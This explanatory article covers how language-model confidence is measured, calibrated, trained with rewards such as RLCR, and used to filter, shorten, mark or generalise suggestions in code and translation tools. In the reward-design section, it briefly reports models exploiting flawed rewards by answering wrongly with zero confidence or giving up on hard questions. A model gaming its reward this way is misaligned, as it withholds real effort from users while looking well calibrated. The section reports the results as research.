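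In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model then tried to resolve them. After the researchers removed conjectures that were already settled or badly stated, 87 remained, of which the model had solved nine.

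| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Solved | Share solved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% | 56.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% | 54.8 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% | 45.0 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% | 90.0 |

The weighted average of the gaps is 51 points, so the ECE is 0.51. A reliability diagram plots the same information, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share that were right on the vertical axis. If the model were perfectly calibrated, every point would be on the diagonal. Here every point would be far below it, which means the model was overconfident.

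The figures still helped in choosing between conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. Attempting only the 26 conjectures rated 70% or higher would have produced six of the nine solutions with less than a third of the attempts.

Rescaling can make such figures usable as probabilities. The builder collects outputs already known to be right or wrong, works out how often those at each confidence level were right, and uses that rate in place of the stated figure in future. In this example, a stated 72% would become 18%, and a stated 82% would become 38%. A stated 90% would become zero, an absurd result that arises because the group contained only one output, which was wrong. Platt scaling helps avoid this by fitting a smooth S-shaped curve to all the data, adjusting only two numbers. The builder should then check the curve on outputs not used to fit it.

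ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups the outputs. If the ten suggestions in the earlier example are split into two groups of five, the ECE is 3 points. With one group of ten, it is zero, because the average confidence and the share right are both 60%. With ten groups of one, it is 33 points, because each suggestion is either 0% or 100% right. Two published ECEs are therefore comparable only if the evaluators used similar groups and enough data.

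### Why calibration is not enough

Rescaling can produce excellent calibration while making the scores useless for telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. If confidence is barely related to correctness, the best-fitting curve is nearly flat, so every output receives about the same score. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) calls this "bucket collapse" and warns that it can bring the ECE close to zero.

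Suppose programmers accept 220 of every 1,000 suggestions. One predictor gives every suggestion a 22% chance of being accepted. Another gives 200 suggestions a 60% chance and the other 800 a 12.5% chance, and programmers accept 120 of the first group and 100 of the second. Both predictors are perfectly calibrated. The next table uses the times from the earlier worked example, in which checking a suggestion takes 3 seconds and accepting it saves 15, so the threshold is 20%.

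| | Always 22% | 60% or 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC, counting ties as half | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 200 |
| Accepted | 220 | 120 |
| Net time saved | 300 seconds | 1,200 seconds |

The constant predictor can only show all 1,000 suggestions, as it does at a threshold of 20%, or none, as it would at 25%. The other predictor hides 100 acceptable suggestions along with 700 bad ones, and saves the programmer four times as much time.

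The Brier score does distinguish the two. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right output as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The constant predictor scores 0.172 and the other 0.136. A related skill score measures the improvement over always giving the average rate. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) reports a skill score of −0.34 for raw token probabilities on individual lines of code, which is worse than always giving the average rate. After Platt scaling, the skill score was still low, and the good ECE was another case of bucket collapse.

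Calibration still matters once a predictor can discriminate, especially near the threshold. Suppose that of 1,000 suggestions, 300 have a 5% chance of acceptance, 300 have 15%, 200 have 25% and 200 have 50%. With the same costs and a threshold of 20%, the results are:

| Confidence | Shown | Accepted | Rejected | Net time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 400 | 150 | 250 | 1,050 seconds |
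| 10 points too high | 700 | 195 | 505 | 825 seconds |
| Up to 10 points too low | 200 | 100 | 100 | 900 seconds |

If an assistant overestimates the chance that a suggestion is right by ten points, users lose about a fifth of the time saved and reject twice as many suggestions. If it underestimates the chance by up to ten points, it shows half as many suggestions. The same error would make no difference to suggestions with a 50% chance, which stay above the threshold either way. A builder who sets a low threshold should therefore check calibration around that threshold rather than rely on the average over the whole range.

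The Copilot acceptance predictor had an expected calibration error of 0.10, which Mozannar and colleagues considered good calibration. That is an average error of 10 percentage points, half of a 20% threshold. To filter suggestions, they chose cut-offs by checking how often programmers had rejected the suggestions that scored below them, so they did not have to assume the predicted probabilities were accurate.

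### How well current models are calibrated

Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the evidence comes from outside researchers, and the results vary a lot between models and tasks.

*ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. Five models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time. These scores don't isolate calibration, because a model can improve its Brier score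 by answering more questions correctly as well as by judging its answers better.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports expected calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on a task of filling gaps in proofs, and higher errors for the other models. At GPT-5.2's highest confidence level, the calibration error was 0.008. A rule that showed only GPT-5.2's most confident answers would have worked well, despite the model's mediocre overall calibration.

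These errors are far smaller than the 0.51 for open conjectures. One reason for the gap is probably that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave its estimates before attempting the conjectures, so it was forecasting its success rather than judging a finished answer. Khaitan and colleagues also included only conjectures that the model rated at 50% or more, which tends to select overestimates. An assistant faces a similar difficulty when it predicts whether it can complete a long task, and a good record on short questions is weak evidence that its forecast is reliable.

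Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, often makes calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this stage on multiple-choice questions, using token probabilities to measure confidence. Training the models to follow instructions raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Presenting the questions in a chat format added another 2.7 points to the ECE. The effect varied by model, with ECE rising from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

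In the same study, the models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in a user's message. The difference averaged 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings such as "high". A builder can reduce overconfidence without retraining by presenting the model's answer as if the user had proposed it, then asking the model how likely the answer is to be right.

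Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers has a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this way on mathematics. Its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 88% to above 98%, although it still got most of them wrong. Nearly every answer had confidence so close to 100% that most thresholds would exclude nothing.

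### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues proposed a reward that does, and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives

- 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right
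- −*q*² if the answer is wrong

This is the ordinary reward minus the squared error used in the Brier score. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model scores highest on average when it states its confidence accurately. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% scores 0.49 on average, while stating 100% scores 0.40 and stating 50% scores 0.45. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The first term grows with *p*, so the model also scores highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right.

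Suppose someone draws a threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1 and shows the answer only if the confidence *q* is above *t*. A shown answer scores 1 − *t* if right and −*t* if wrong, and a withheld answer scores 0. The RLCR reward is exactly twice the average of this score, so it trains confidence for use at any threshold. This suits a builder who doesn't yet know how much harm a wrong suggestion will do.

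Small changes to the reward formula can make it favor wrong answers. If the reward is the squared-error penalty alone, an answer with a 70% chance of being right, given with an honest 70% confidence, scores −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0, the highest possible score. When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on this reward in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, the model's accuracy fell almost to zero.

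They also tried doubling the penalty while keeping the point for a right answer. The best expected reward is then 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is below 50%, so the model scores higher by giving up on hard questions. On questions with some of the supporting text removed, accuracy was 9.6% on the hardest group and 53.0% on the easiest, compared with 21.0% and 62.7% with a reward for correctness alone. Good calibration can hide this failure, so a builder should check accuracy on hard questions separately.

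Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, using questions that required facts from several paragraphs. They compared it with methods for getting confidence estimates from a model trained on correctness alone, then repeated the comparison on six unfamiliar sets of questions.

| Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, unfamiliar questions | ECE, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
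| Stated, ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated, RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. Token probabilities had the best AUROC on familiar questions, and rescaling could have corrected much of their calibration error, so a builder with access to them may not need to retrain the model. RLCR's clearest advantage was on unfamiliar questions, where its confidence still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. But its calibration worsened there, and the average error of 21 points is too large for a threshold to work as intended without further checks.

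RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty, which takes time. Leaving this out cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113 and raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 on familiar questions. Asking an ordinarily trained model for the same analysis barely helped, and its ECE was 0.34. The reward accounts for most of the improvement, and a fast assistant can skip the analysis and still keep much of that improvement.

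Researchers disagree about how RLCR affects accuracy. In the experiment above, accuracy was less than one percentage point lower with RLCR, at 62.1% against 63.0%. Ma and colleagues found a larger loss when they trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems. On one benchmark, 26.7% of its solutions were right with RLCR, against 32.0% with ordinary training. The proof that RLCR rewards accuracy concerns the best possible model, but Ma and colleagues argue that during training, adjustments that reduce overconfidence interfere with those that improve answers.

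Their alternative rewards the answer and the confidence figure separately. It rewards the answer's tokens only for correctness, and the confidence figure for being close to a target that combines whether this answer was right with the share of eight attempts that were right. Accuracy on the same benchmark was 31.4%, and the ECE was 0.22, compared with 0.23 for RLCR and 0.39 for ordinary training. Tan and colleagues object that the method uses the absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. For example, if the target weighted its two parts equally, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best to state 85%. But the measured calibration was at least as good as RLCR's, so the flaw may matter less in practice than in theory.

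Other successors change what the confidence refers to. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning. Puri and colleagues trained a model to give several answers, each with its own confidence, such as 40% for tuberculosis, 30% for pneumonia and 30% for bronchitis. On a set of medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, its three answers included more correct ones than three separate attempts by a model trained with RLCR. But its top answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the RLCR model, so the method is better suited to an assistant that can show a short list than to one with room for a single suggestion.

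## Choosing how much to suggest

Most systems can control how long a suggestion is as well as whether to show it. A longer suggestion saves more typing if it is right, but it takes longer to read and is less likely to be entirely right.

Suppose each correct word saves the user five keystrokes, reading a suggestion takes as long as two keystrokes plus one for each word, and the user rejects any suggestion that contains a mistake. The next table shows the average saving when each word has a 90%, 80% or 60% chance of being right, provided the words before it are right.

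| Words suggested | Saving at 90% per word | Saving at 80% per word | Saving at 60% per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 2.7 | −1.8 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 2.2 | −3.4 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 1.2 | −5.1 |
| 6 | 7.9 | −0.1 | −6.6 |

If each word has an 80% chance of being right, the best length is three words, even though all three will be right only 51% of the time. A single word is much more likely to be right but saves less than half as much. At 90% per word, the best length is six words. At 60%, no length saves anything, so the best length is zero and the system should suggest nothing. A system that always picked the suggestion with the highest confidence would offer one word in all three cases.

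### The expected-benefit method

After the TransType trial, Foster and colleagues built a predictor that makes this calculation after every keystroke. It offers one continuation of the translator's text instead of a menu, and the continuation can run to several words. They assumed that translators correct a proposal only by erasing characters from its end. The benefit then depends on *k*, the number of characters at the start of the proposal that are right, and on *l*, its total length. The expected benefit of a proposal *x* is

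*B*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*k*) × *B*(*x*, *k*), summed over every *k* from 0 to *l*

Here *p*(*k*), the probability that exactly *k* characters are right, equals the probability that the first *k* are right minus the probability that the first *k* + 1 are right. If the first seven characters of a proposal have a 60% chance of being right and the first eight have a 45% chance, the chance that exactly seven are right is 15%. When *k* equals *l*, *p*(*k*) is the probability that the whole proposal is right. These probabilities come from a statistical model that predicts each French word from the English sentence and the two French words before it. For part of a word, the predictor adds the probabilities of all words that begin with those letters.

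The benefit for a given *k* depends on whether the translator accepts. Accepting saves *k* keystrokes of typing. It costs one keystroke for the accept command, one for each of the *l* − *k* wrong characters, and the time spent reading, *R*₁. The benefit of accepting is therefore

*k* − (*l* − *k* + 1) − *R*₁ = (2*k* − *l*) − 1 − *R*₁

A translator who rejects the proposal loses only the reading time, *R*₀. Foster and colleagues called 2*k* − *l* the gain and assumed that the chance of acceptance depends only on the gain. In the logs of the nine translators, that chance was very low when the gain was negative and rose quickly as the gain increased.

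Foster and colleagues used the same logs to estimate how long translators took to read a proposal. They measured the time from a proposal's appearance to the translator's next action, excluding gaps of more than five seconds, and fitted a straight line relating this time to the proposal's length. They fitted accepted and rejected proposals separately because translators often rejected a proposal without reading it. They then converted the times into keystrokes at 304 milliseconds each, the speed of translators typing rapidly with no predictions on the screen.

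In their "evenir à" example, seven of the eight proposed characters are right, so the gain is 2 × 7 − 8 = 6. The calculation for *k* = 7 is:

| Step | Keystrokes |
|---|---|
| Typing saved by accepting | 7 |
| Accepting, then erasing one character | −2 |
| Reading before accepting | −4.2 |
| Benefit of accepting | 0.8 |
| Benefit of rejecting | −0.2 |
| Expected benefit, with a 25% chance of acceptance | 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.05 |

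A proposal with seven correct characters out of eight therefore saves about 15 milliseconds. With this reading time, accepting a proposal saves time only if the gain is more than five characters, which helps explain why TransType's short completions slowed people down.

It isn't known in advance that *k* will be 7, so the predictor averages over all possible values of *k*. If the first letter were wrong, a translator who accepted the proposal by mistake would lose 8 + 1 + 4.2 = 13.2 keystrokes. Even a 1% chance of that mistake would outweigh the 0.05 keystrokes gained when seven characters are right.

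To choose a proposal, the predictor finds the most likely sequence of each length from one to five words. It calculates the expected benefit of each and shows the best one, or nothing if none has a positive benefit. The most likely sequence of a given length is not always the most beneficial, but checking every possible sequence would take far too long. With the five-word limit, the search took an average of 0.03 seconds on a computer of the time and 0.57 seconds at worst.

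### The simulation

Foster and colleagues tested the predictor on 5,020 sentences from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. A program simulated the translator. It compared each proposal with the published French text to find *k*, then accepted or rejected the proposal at random with the probability estimated from the logs. The next table shows the effort saved, measured in keystrokes and including reading time. Negative figures mean the tool added work.

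| Method | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always propose this many words | −8.5% | −0.4% | −3.6% | −11.6% | −20.8% |
| Highest expected benefit, up to this many words | 5.3% | 10.1% | 10.7% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| The same, with probabilities corrected for length | 5.8% | 10.7% | 12.0% | 12.5% | 12.6% |
| Perfect choice of length, up to this many words | 7.9% | 17.9% | 24.5% | 27.7% | 29.2% |

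Suggestions of a fixed length added work at every length, while choosing the length by expected benefit always saved some. But the saving peaked when the limit was three words. Raising the limit should do no harm, because the predictor can still propose fewer words, so its probabilities for longer suggestions must have been inaccurate. Foster and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the probabilities for each length by a separate factor, tuned on other text. The saving then rose to 12.6% with a limit of five words.

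The correction shows why calibration matters more when a system compares suggestions of different lengths. If its confidence is too high only for long suggestions, the system will choose them too often, even if its calibration looks good on average.

The last row of the table comes from a predictor that was given the number of correct characters in each candidate. It saved 29.2%, using the same kind of word sequences. Better estimates of where a translation goes wrong could therefore more than double the saving, even if the translations did not improve.

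Foster and colleagues also ran the predictor with two idealised users, adjusting it to suit each of them:

| Simulated user | Saving, up to 3 words | Saving, up to 5 words |
|---|---|---|
| Reads instantly and accepts only helpful proposals | 51.8% | 50.9% |
| Reads at normal speed and accepts only helpful proposals | 17.2% | 16.1% |
| Reads at normal speed and accepts as the translators did | 10.7% | 9.7% |

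Reading time removes about two thirds of the possible saving. Imperfect decisions about what to accept remove another six or seven percentage points.

These tests used a simulated translator that behaved exactly as the predictor assumed. Foster and colleagues argued that their estimates were cautious, so the saving would be overstated only for people who read more slowly or choose less well than their model. For the original tool's one-word proposals and older translation model, the simulation gave a loss of 11.5%. Real translators in the trial worked 17% more slowly, so the same text took about 20% longer. Foster and colleagues pointed out that the two set-ups differed in many ways, including the type of text. But if the simulation was too optimistic by the same amount for the new predictor, most of the 12.6% saving would disappear.

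### Trials with real translators

Six translators tested TransType2, the successor project, on manuals for Xerox printers and copiers. Macklovitch reports that in the third of five rounds they tried one version that offered several short completions and another that offered a single completion running to the end of the sentence. They clearly preferred the single long completion, because reading and comparing several options took too long. They could also accept just part of a completion, which makes long proposals less risky than in Foster and colleagues' calculation, where the translator has to accept the whole proposal and erase the errors.

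In the fourth round, five of the six translators worked 30% to 55% faster than in an unassisted session, and the sixth worked 6% slower. The team then discovered that 41% of the test sentences were also in the system's training material. Without them, the average gain fell from 32% to 20%. In a separate check, the assisted translations had no more errors than the unassisted ones.

The team kept such sentences out of the fifth round. Four of the five translators with a baseline were 13% to 29% faster than in their first unassisted session, and the other was 21% slower. Translators averaged 1,346 words an hour in the second unassisted session, compared with 996 with the tool, but the text in that session was unusually easy, and 27% of its sentences were repeated within it.

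These results are more encouraging than the original trial's, but they don't test Foster and colleagues' rule, because a completion that always runs to the end of the sentence involves no choice of length. The improvement may have come from better translation models, practice or partial acceptance. The expected-benefit formula also doesn't cover the translators' complaint that TransType2 did not learn from their corrections. They had to fix the same mistakes repeatedly and said they would not use the system unless this changed.

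Later studies compared interactive prediction with post-editing, in which a machine translates the whole text and a person corrects it. *Interactive translation prediction versus conventional post-editing in practice* reports that nine professional translators, with little training, could work as fast with interactive prediction as with post-editing. The 15 professionals in *The impact of traditional and interactive post-editing on Machine Translation User Experience* (2023) preferred the interactive method because they felt more in control. Both results suggest that people can work well with a full-length proposal that changes as they type, but neither shows how long each prediction should be.

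### Why maximising acceptance shortens suggestions

Using logs to choose the length that users are most likely to accept tends to produce suggestions that are too short. Suppose a programmer has a 60% chance of accepting a single line, which takes 1 second to check and saves 5 seconds if accepted, and a 35% chance of accepting a ten-line block, which takes 6 seconds to check and saves 40 if accepted. After subtracting checking time, the line saves 2 seconds on average and the block saves 8, but a system that maximises acceptance would show the line. If it then offered the rest of the code one line at a time, its acceptance rate would be high, but the programmer would have to stop ten times to check code that could have been shown all at once.

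Mozannar and colleagues tested for this bias using HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with correct solutions. They trained a model to predict whether programmers would accept a suggestion, using only the suggestion and the surrounding code. They then cut each solution off after every token and had the model score each version, from the first token alone to the complete solution. Every version contained only correct code, so ideally the complete solution would have scored highest.

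When the context was only the problem description, the top-scoring lengths were spread almost evenly from very short to complete. When the context also included the first one to three lines of the solution, the top-scoring version was in the shortest fifth for more than 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was a single token. Mozannar and colleagues noted that the model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot showed. If many of those were short, some of the bias toward short suggestions may reflect what Copilot tends to show rather than what programmers prefer.

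GitHub's *The road to better completions* (2025) describes the same problem in Copilot. The company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It began to optimise for other measures too, including how many characters users accept and keep. An early version trained with reinforcement learning erred in the other direction, producing completions that were too long and padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary commentary. GitHub reports that its new model raised accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, so longer useful suggestions don't have to mean fewer acceptances.

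The bias can also affect a system that uses acceptance only to decide whether to show a finished suggestion. In the example above, the time formula gives a threshold of 1 / 5, or 20%, for the single line and 6 / 40, or 15%, for the block. If a builder applied the 20% threshold to both, the system would hide a block with an 18% chance of acceptance, although showing it would save 1.2 seconds on average.

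### Cutting code and marking doubtful parts

Some parts of a suggestion are easier to predict than others. A language model may correctly predict which library function a programmer needs but not how the programmer wants to handle an empty file. A system can end the suggestion before the uncertain part, or show all of it and mark the part that needs checking.

*R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) describes a method that can do either. A language model writes 31 completions for the same place in a file, and the method treats each as code the programmer might want. It takes the most probable completion as the suggestion and compares it with the whole set. In a simplified version of the paper's scoring, an unmarked token earns 1 point if the programmer keeps it and loses 1 if the programmer deletes it. A token marked "unsure" earns 0.7 if kept and loses 0.3 if deleted, because the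 programmer will check it, which takes time but makes an error easier to fix.

If a token has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is 2*p* − 1 without a mark and *p* − 0.3 with one. A cut token scores zero. The system should therefore leave a token unmarked when *p* is above 70%, mark it when *p* is between 30% and 70%, and cut it when *p* is below 30%. Marking has the same role as LookOut's option to ask the user before acting.

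In real code, a system can't treat each token separately, because one unexpected choice can change everything after it. Johnson and colleagues therefore scored a suggestion by the edits needed to turn it into each of the 31 completions, and searched for the set of marks with the best average score. They chose the suggestion's length by searching over cutoff points in the same way, ignoring any edits after the cutoff.

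They tested the marks on 45,000 examples from code files in four programming languages, using the rest of each file to represent what the programmer wanted. Their method had an F1 score of 72, against 64 for the best rule based on token probabilities. The F1 score is high only if the marks cover most of the tokens that need editing and few of the others. The gap was much smaller on their own measure of usefulness, where their method scored 84.4, the best probability rule 83.5, and marking as much code as possible 81.8. A builder who relied on that measure alone might accept a tool that marks nearly everything, which would not help a programmer find the errors.

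When used to cut suggestions short, the method balanced correct and incorrect characters better than stopping after a fixed number of lines or when the probability fell too low. It can also select separate pieces of a suggestion. When the model could not predict the structure of the code, the method selected function calls the programmer would probably need, with an average of 3.6 correct tokens and 2.1 incorrect ones, compared with 1.2 correct and 3.0 incorrect for listing every predicted call.

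The method took between one second and one minute to run, which is too slow for suggestions that appear while someone is typing. Johnson and colleagues said they explored training a faster model to imitate it. Like other measures of agreement, the method also misses any error that appears in every completion.

Whether highlights help people depends on what they mark. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short tasks, each with a flawed completion to correct. Each programmer did one task with no highlights, one with highlights on tokens that the language model had given a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that people were likely to edit. Both kinds of highlighting covered about the same amount of code.

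| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Share of tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |

Highlighting low-probability tokens had no measurable benefit. A variable name can have a low probability just because other names would work too. The language model can also assign a high probability to a mistake. In one task, it used the wrong function name and a keyword that does not exist in Python, and this highlighting missed both.

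Highlighting likely edits made programmers faster than highlighting low-probability tokens did. The advantage over no highlights was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could easily be due to chance. The highlights were also unusually good, because Vasconcelos and colleagues had asked other programmers to correct the same three completions and highlighted the tokens that at least four out of six had changed. An ordinary assistant would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected.

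Even good highlights may give people false confidence in the rest of the code. One completion had a single highlight, on an unwanted "0". Deleting the "0" made the code pass all the tests, but it still failed in a case they did not cover.

### Removing or generalising claims in long answers

An assistant faces a similar choice with a long answer. A biography might contain 27 correct claims and three wrong ones, and withholding all 30 because of those three would deprive the user of most of the help.

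In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed removing claims that score below a confidence threshold, chosen so that the remaining answer has a known chance of being entirely right. The procedure starts with a calibration set of answers that someone has checked. A language model splits each answer into claims and gives each one a confidence score. For each answer, the builder notes the highest score of any wrong claim, since a threshold just above it would remove all of that answer's errors.

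Suppose there are 99 calibration answers and the target is 90%. The builder takes the score of the highest-scoring error in each answer, sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold just above the 90th. If a new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the highest-scoring error in its answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among those scores. The threshold removes it in 90 of those positions, so the remaining answer has at least a 90% chance of containing no errors.

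Mohri and Hashimoto report that removing some claims from GPT-4's answers raised the share that were entirely correct from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for questions people had typed into a search engine, and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems. They also report that the answers kept most of their claims.

The guarantee holds only on average over all questions, so answers about obscure subjects can be wrong more often than the target allows. It also depends on new questions resembling the calibration set. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) points out that a change in how people phrase their questions, or in the model that answers them, can break this condition. The guarantee also counts an answer as correct when all its claims have been removed.

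When a filter removes claims from a model's answers, empty answers can account for most of the apparent success. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports results for two older models that answered questions after several rounds of searching for evidence. With a 95% target, the share of answers that counted as fully supported rose from between 56% and 76% to between 96% and 97%. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the answers empty.

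A newer model did not solve the problem. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which decided for itself when to search again. For questions that people had typed into a search engine, their results imply roughly the following for every 100 questions:

| | No filter | 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim supported | 65 | 15 |
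| At least one unsupported claim | 35 | 2 |
| No answer | 0 | 83 |

Under the guarantee, 98 of the filtered results count as correct, although 83 are blank. The filter removes 33 flawed answers and 50 sound ones. Assuming a blank result does no harm, filtering is worthwhile only if a flawed answer harms the user more than one and a half times as much as a sound one helps. The sound answers that remain may also be much shorter, since the filter keeps only 11% of all claims.

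Two features of the test made the filter especially strict. First, it scored claims by how closely they resembled the retrieved text, and false claims can resemble it as closely as true ones. The guarantee holds however poor the score is, but if the score separates true and false claims badly, the filter has to remove many true claims to catch the false ones. Second, the calibration set had just 30 answers. With so few, the highest-scoring unsupported claim in the whole set determines the threshold for a 95% target, so a single high-scoring error can make the filter remove a large share of later answers. The test used only 60 questions from each source, so the exact figures are uncertain.

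Removing claims one at a time can also damage an argument. If the filter deletes the second step of a proof, the third may no longer make sense. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes coherent factuality, which maps how claims depend on one another and filters them while preserving the reasoning. It notes that this assumes an accurate map, which may not be available. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead draws whole answers from those in which the model has high confidence, and reports that they are more useful than answers filtered afterwards, especially when the claims are closely connected. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence in each claim before it decides which to include.

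A system can also make a doubtful claim less specific. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) calls this selective abstraction. For each claim below the confidence threshold, the model writes a series of increasingly vague versions, such as replacing an exact birth date with the month and year, then with only the year. The system uses the most specific version that exceeds the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. The model then rewrites the answer as continuous text.

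Goren and colleagues measured how much information survives by counting how many people in a database fit each claim. Of about 12.4 million people, 135,340 were born in England and 20,313 in London. On their scale, where a claim that fits everyone scores 0 and a claim that fits one person scores 1, "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. A system that is unsure about London can therefore keep about 70% of the information by naming only the country, while deleting the claim would keep none.

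They compared the two approaches on five models by averaging the share of wrong claims over different amounts of retained information. Generalising doubtful claims instead of deleting them reduced this average by 21% for biographies and 13% for questions on other subjects. For GPT-5.2, the reductions were 36% and 11%. Instructing a model to be as specific as its confidence allowed worked less well. With the same amount of information retained, the share of wrong claims was about 12 percentage points higher for biographies and 10 points higher for the other questions.

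The method does not address wrong claims that the model is confident in, and a vague claim may be useless to someone who needs the detail. Human and automated judges generally preferred the revised answers, but the margin varied between models.

Using a single threshold for every level of detail is also a simplification. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) similarly adjusts how specific each claim is, but the right level of detail depends on what the reader gains or loses as well as on confidence. Suppose a correct date is worth 1 point to the reader, a correct year 0.7 and a correct decade 0.3, while any error loses 2 points. The formula *c* / (*g* + *c*) gives thresholds of 67% for the date, 74% for the year and 87% for the decade. The vaguer claims need more confidence because the reader gains less from them. If the model is 50% confident of the date, 85% of the year and 98%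 of the decade, the expected values are −0.5, 0.295 and 0.254, so it should give the year.

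## Filtering and delaying the suggestions of an existing model

The simplest way to apply these calculations is to leave the language model unchanged and build a small separate program around it. The program can stop a request before it reaches the model, hide the model's output, or wait for a better moment to show it.

### The early Copilot filter

GitHub did not publish the design of Copilot's early filter, but the extension that programmers installed in their editors contained its code. In *copilot internals*, Thakkar (2022) reverse-engineered the extension and described how the filter worked.

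If the cursor was in the middle of a line, the extension requested a suggestion only if blank space, closing brackets or similar characters followed. It then calculated a score from 11 inputs, including the programming language, whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, how long ago that was, the length of the last line, and the last character before the cursor. If the score was below 15%, the extension did not call the language model, so no suggestion appeared.

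The score came from logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the total to a figure between 0 and 100%. An opening round bracket before the cursor had a weight of 0.932, and a closing one −0.999. With the other inputs unchanged, replacing the closing bracket with an opening one multiplies the odds by almost seven, which would raise a score of 10% to 43%. This makes sense because a closing bracket often means the programmer has finished an expression, while an opening one needs something after it.

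Thakkar found no such filter on the panel that programmers opened to request a list of suggestions, which is consistent with showing nothing being worse when someone has asked. In both cases, the extension discarded suggestions that repeated endlessly or that the programmer had already typed.

The code does not show which outcome GitHub trained the score to predict. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain guess in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it was acceptance. If so, a 15% threshold implies that one accepted suggestion makes up for between five and six rejected ones.

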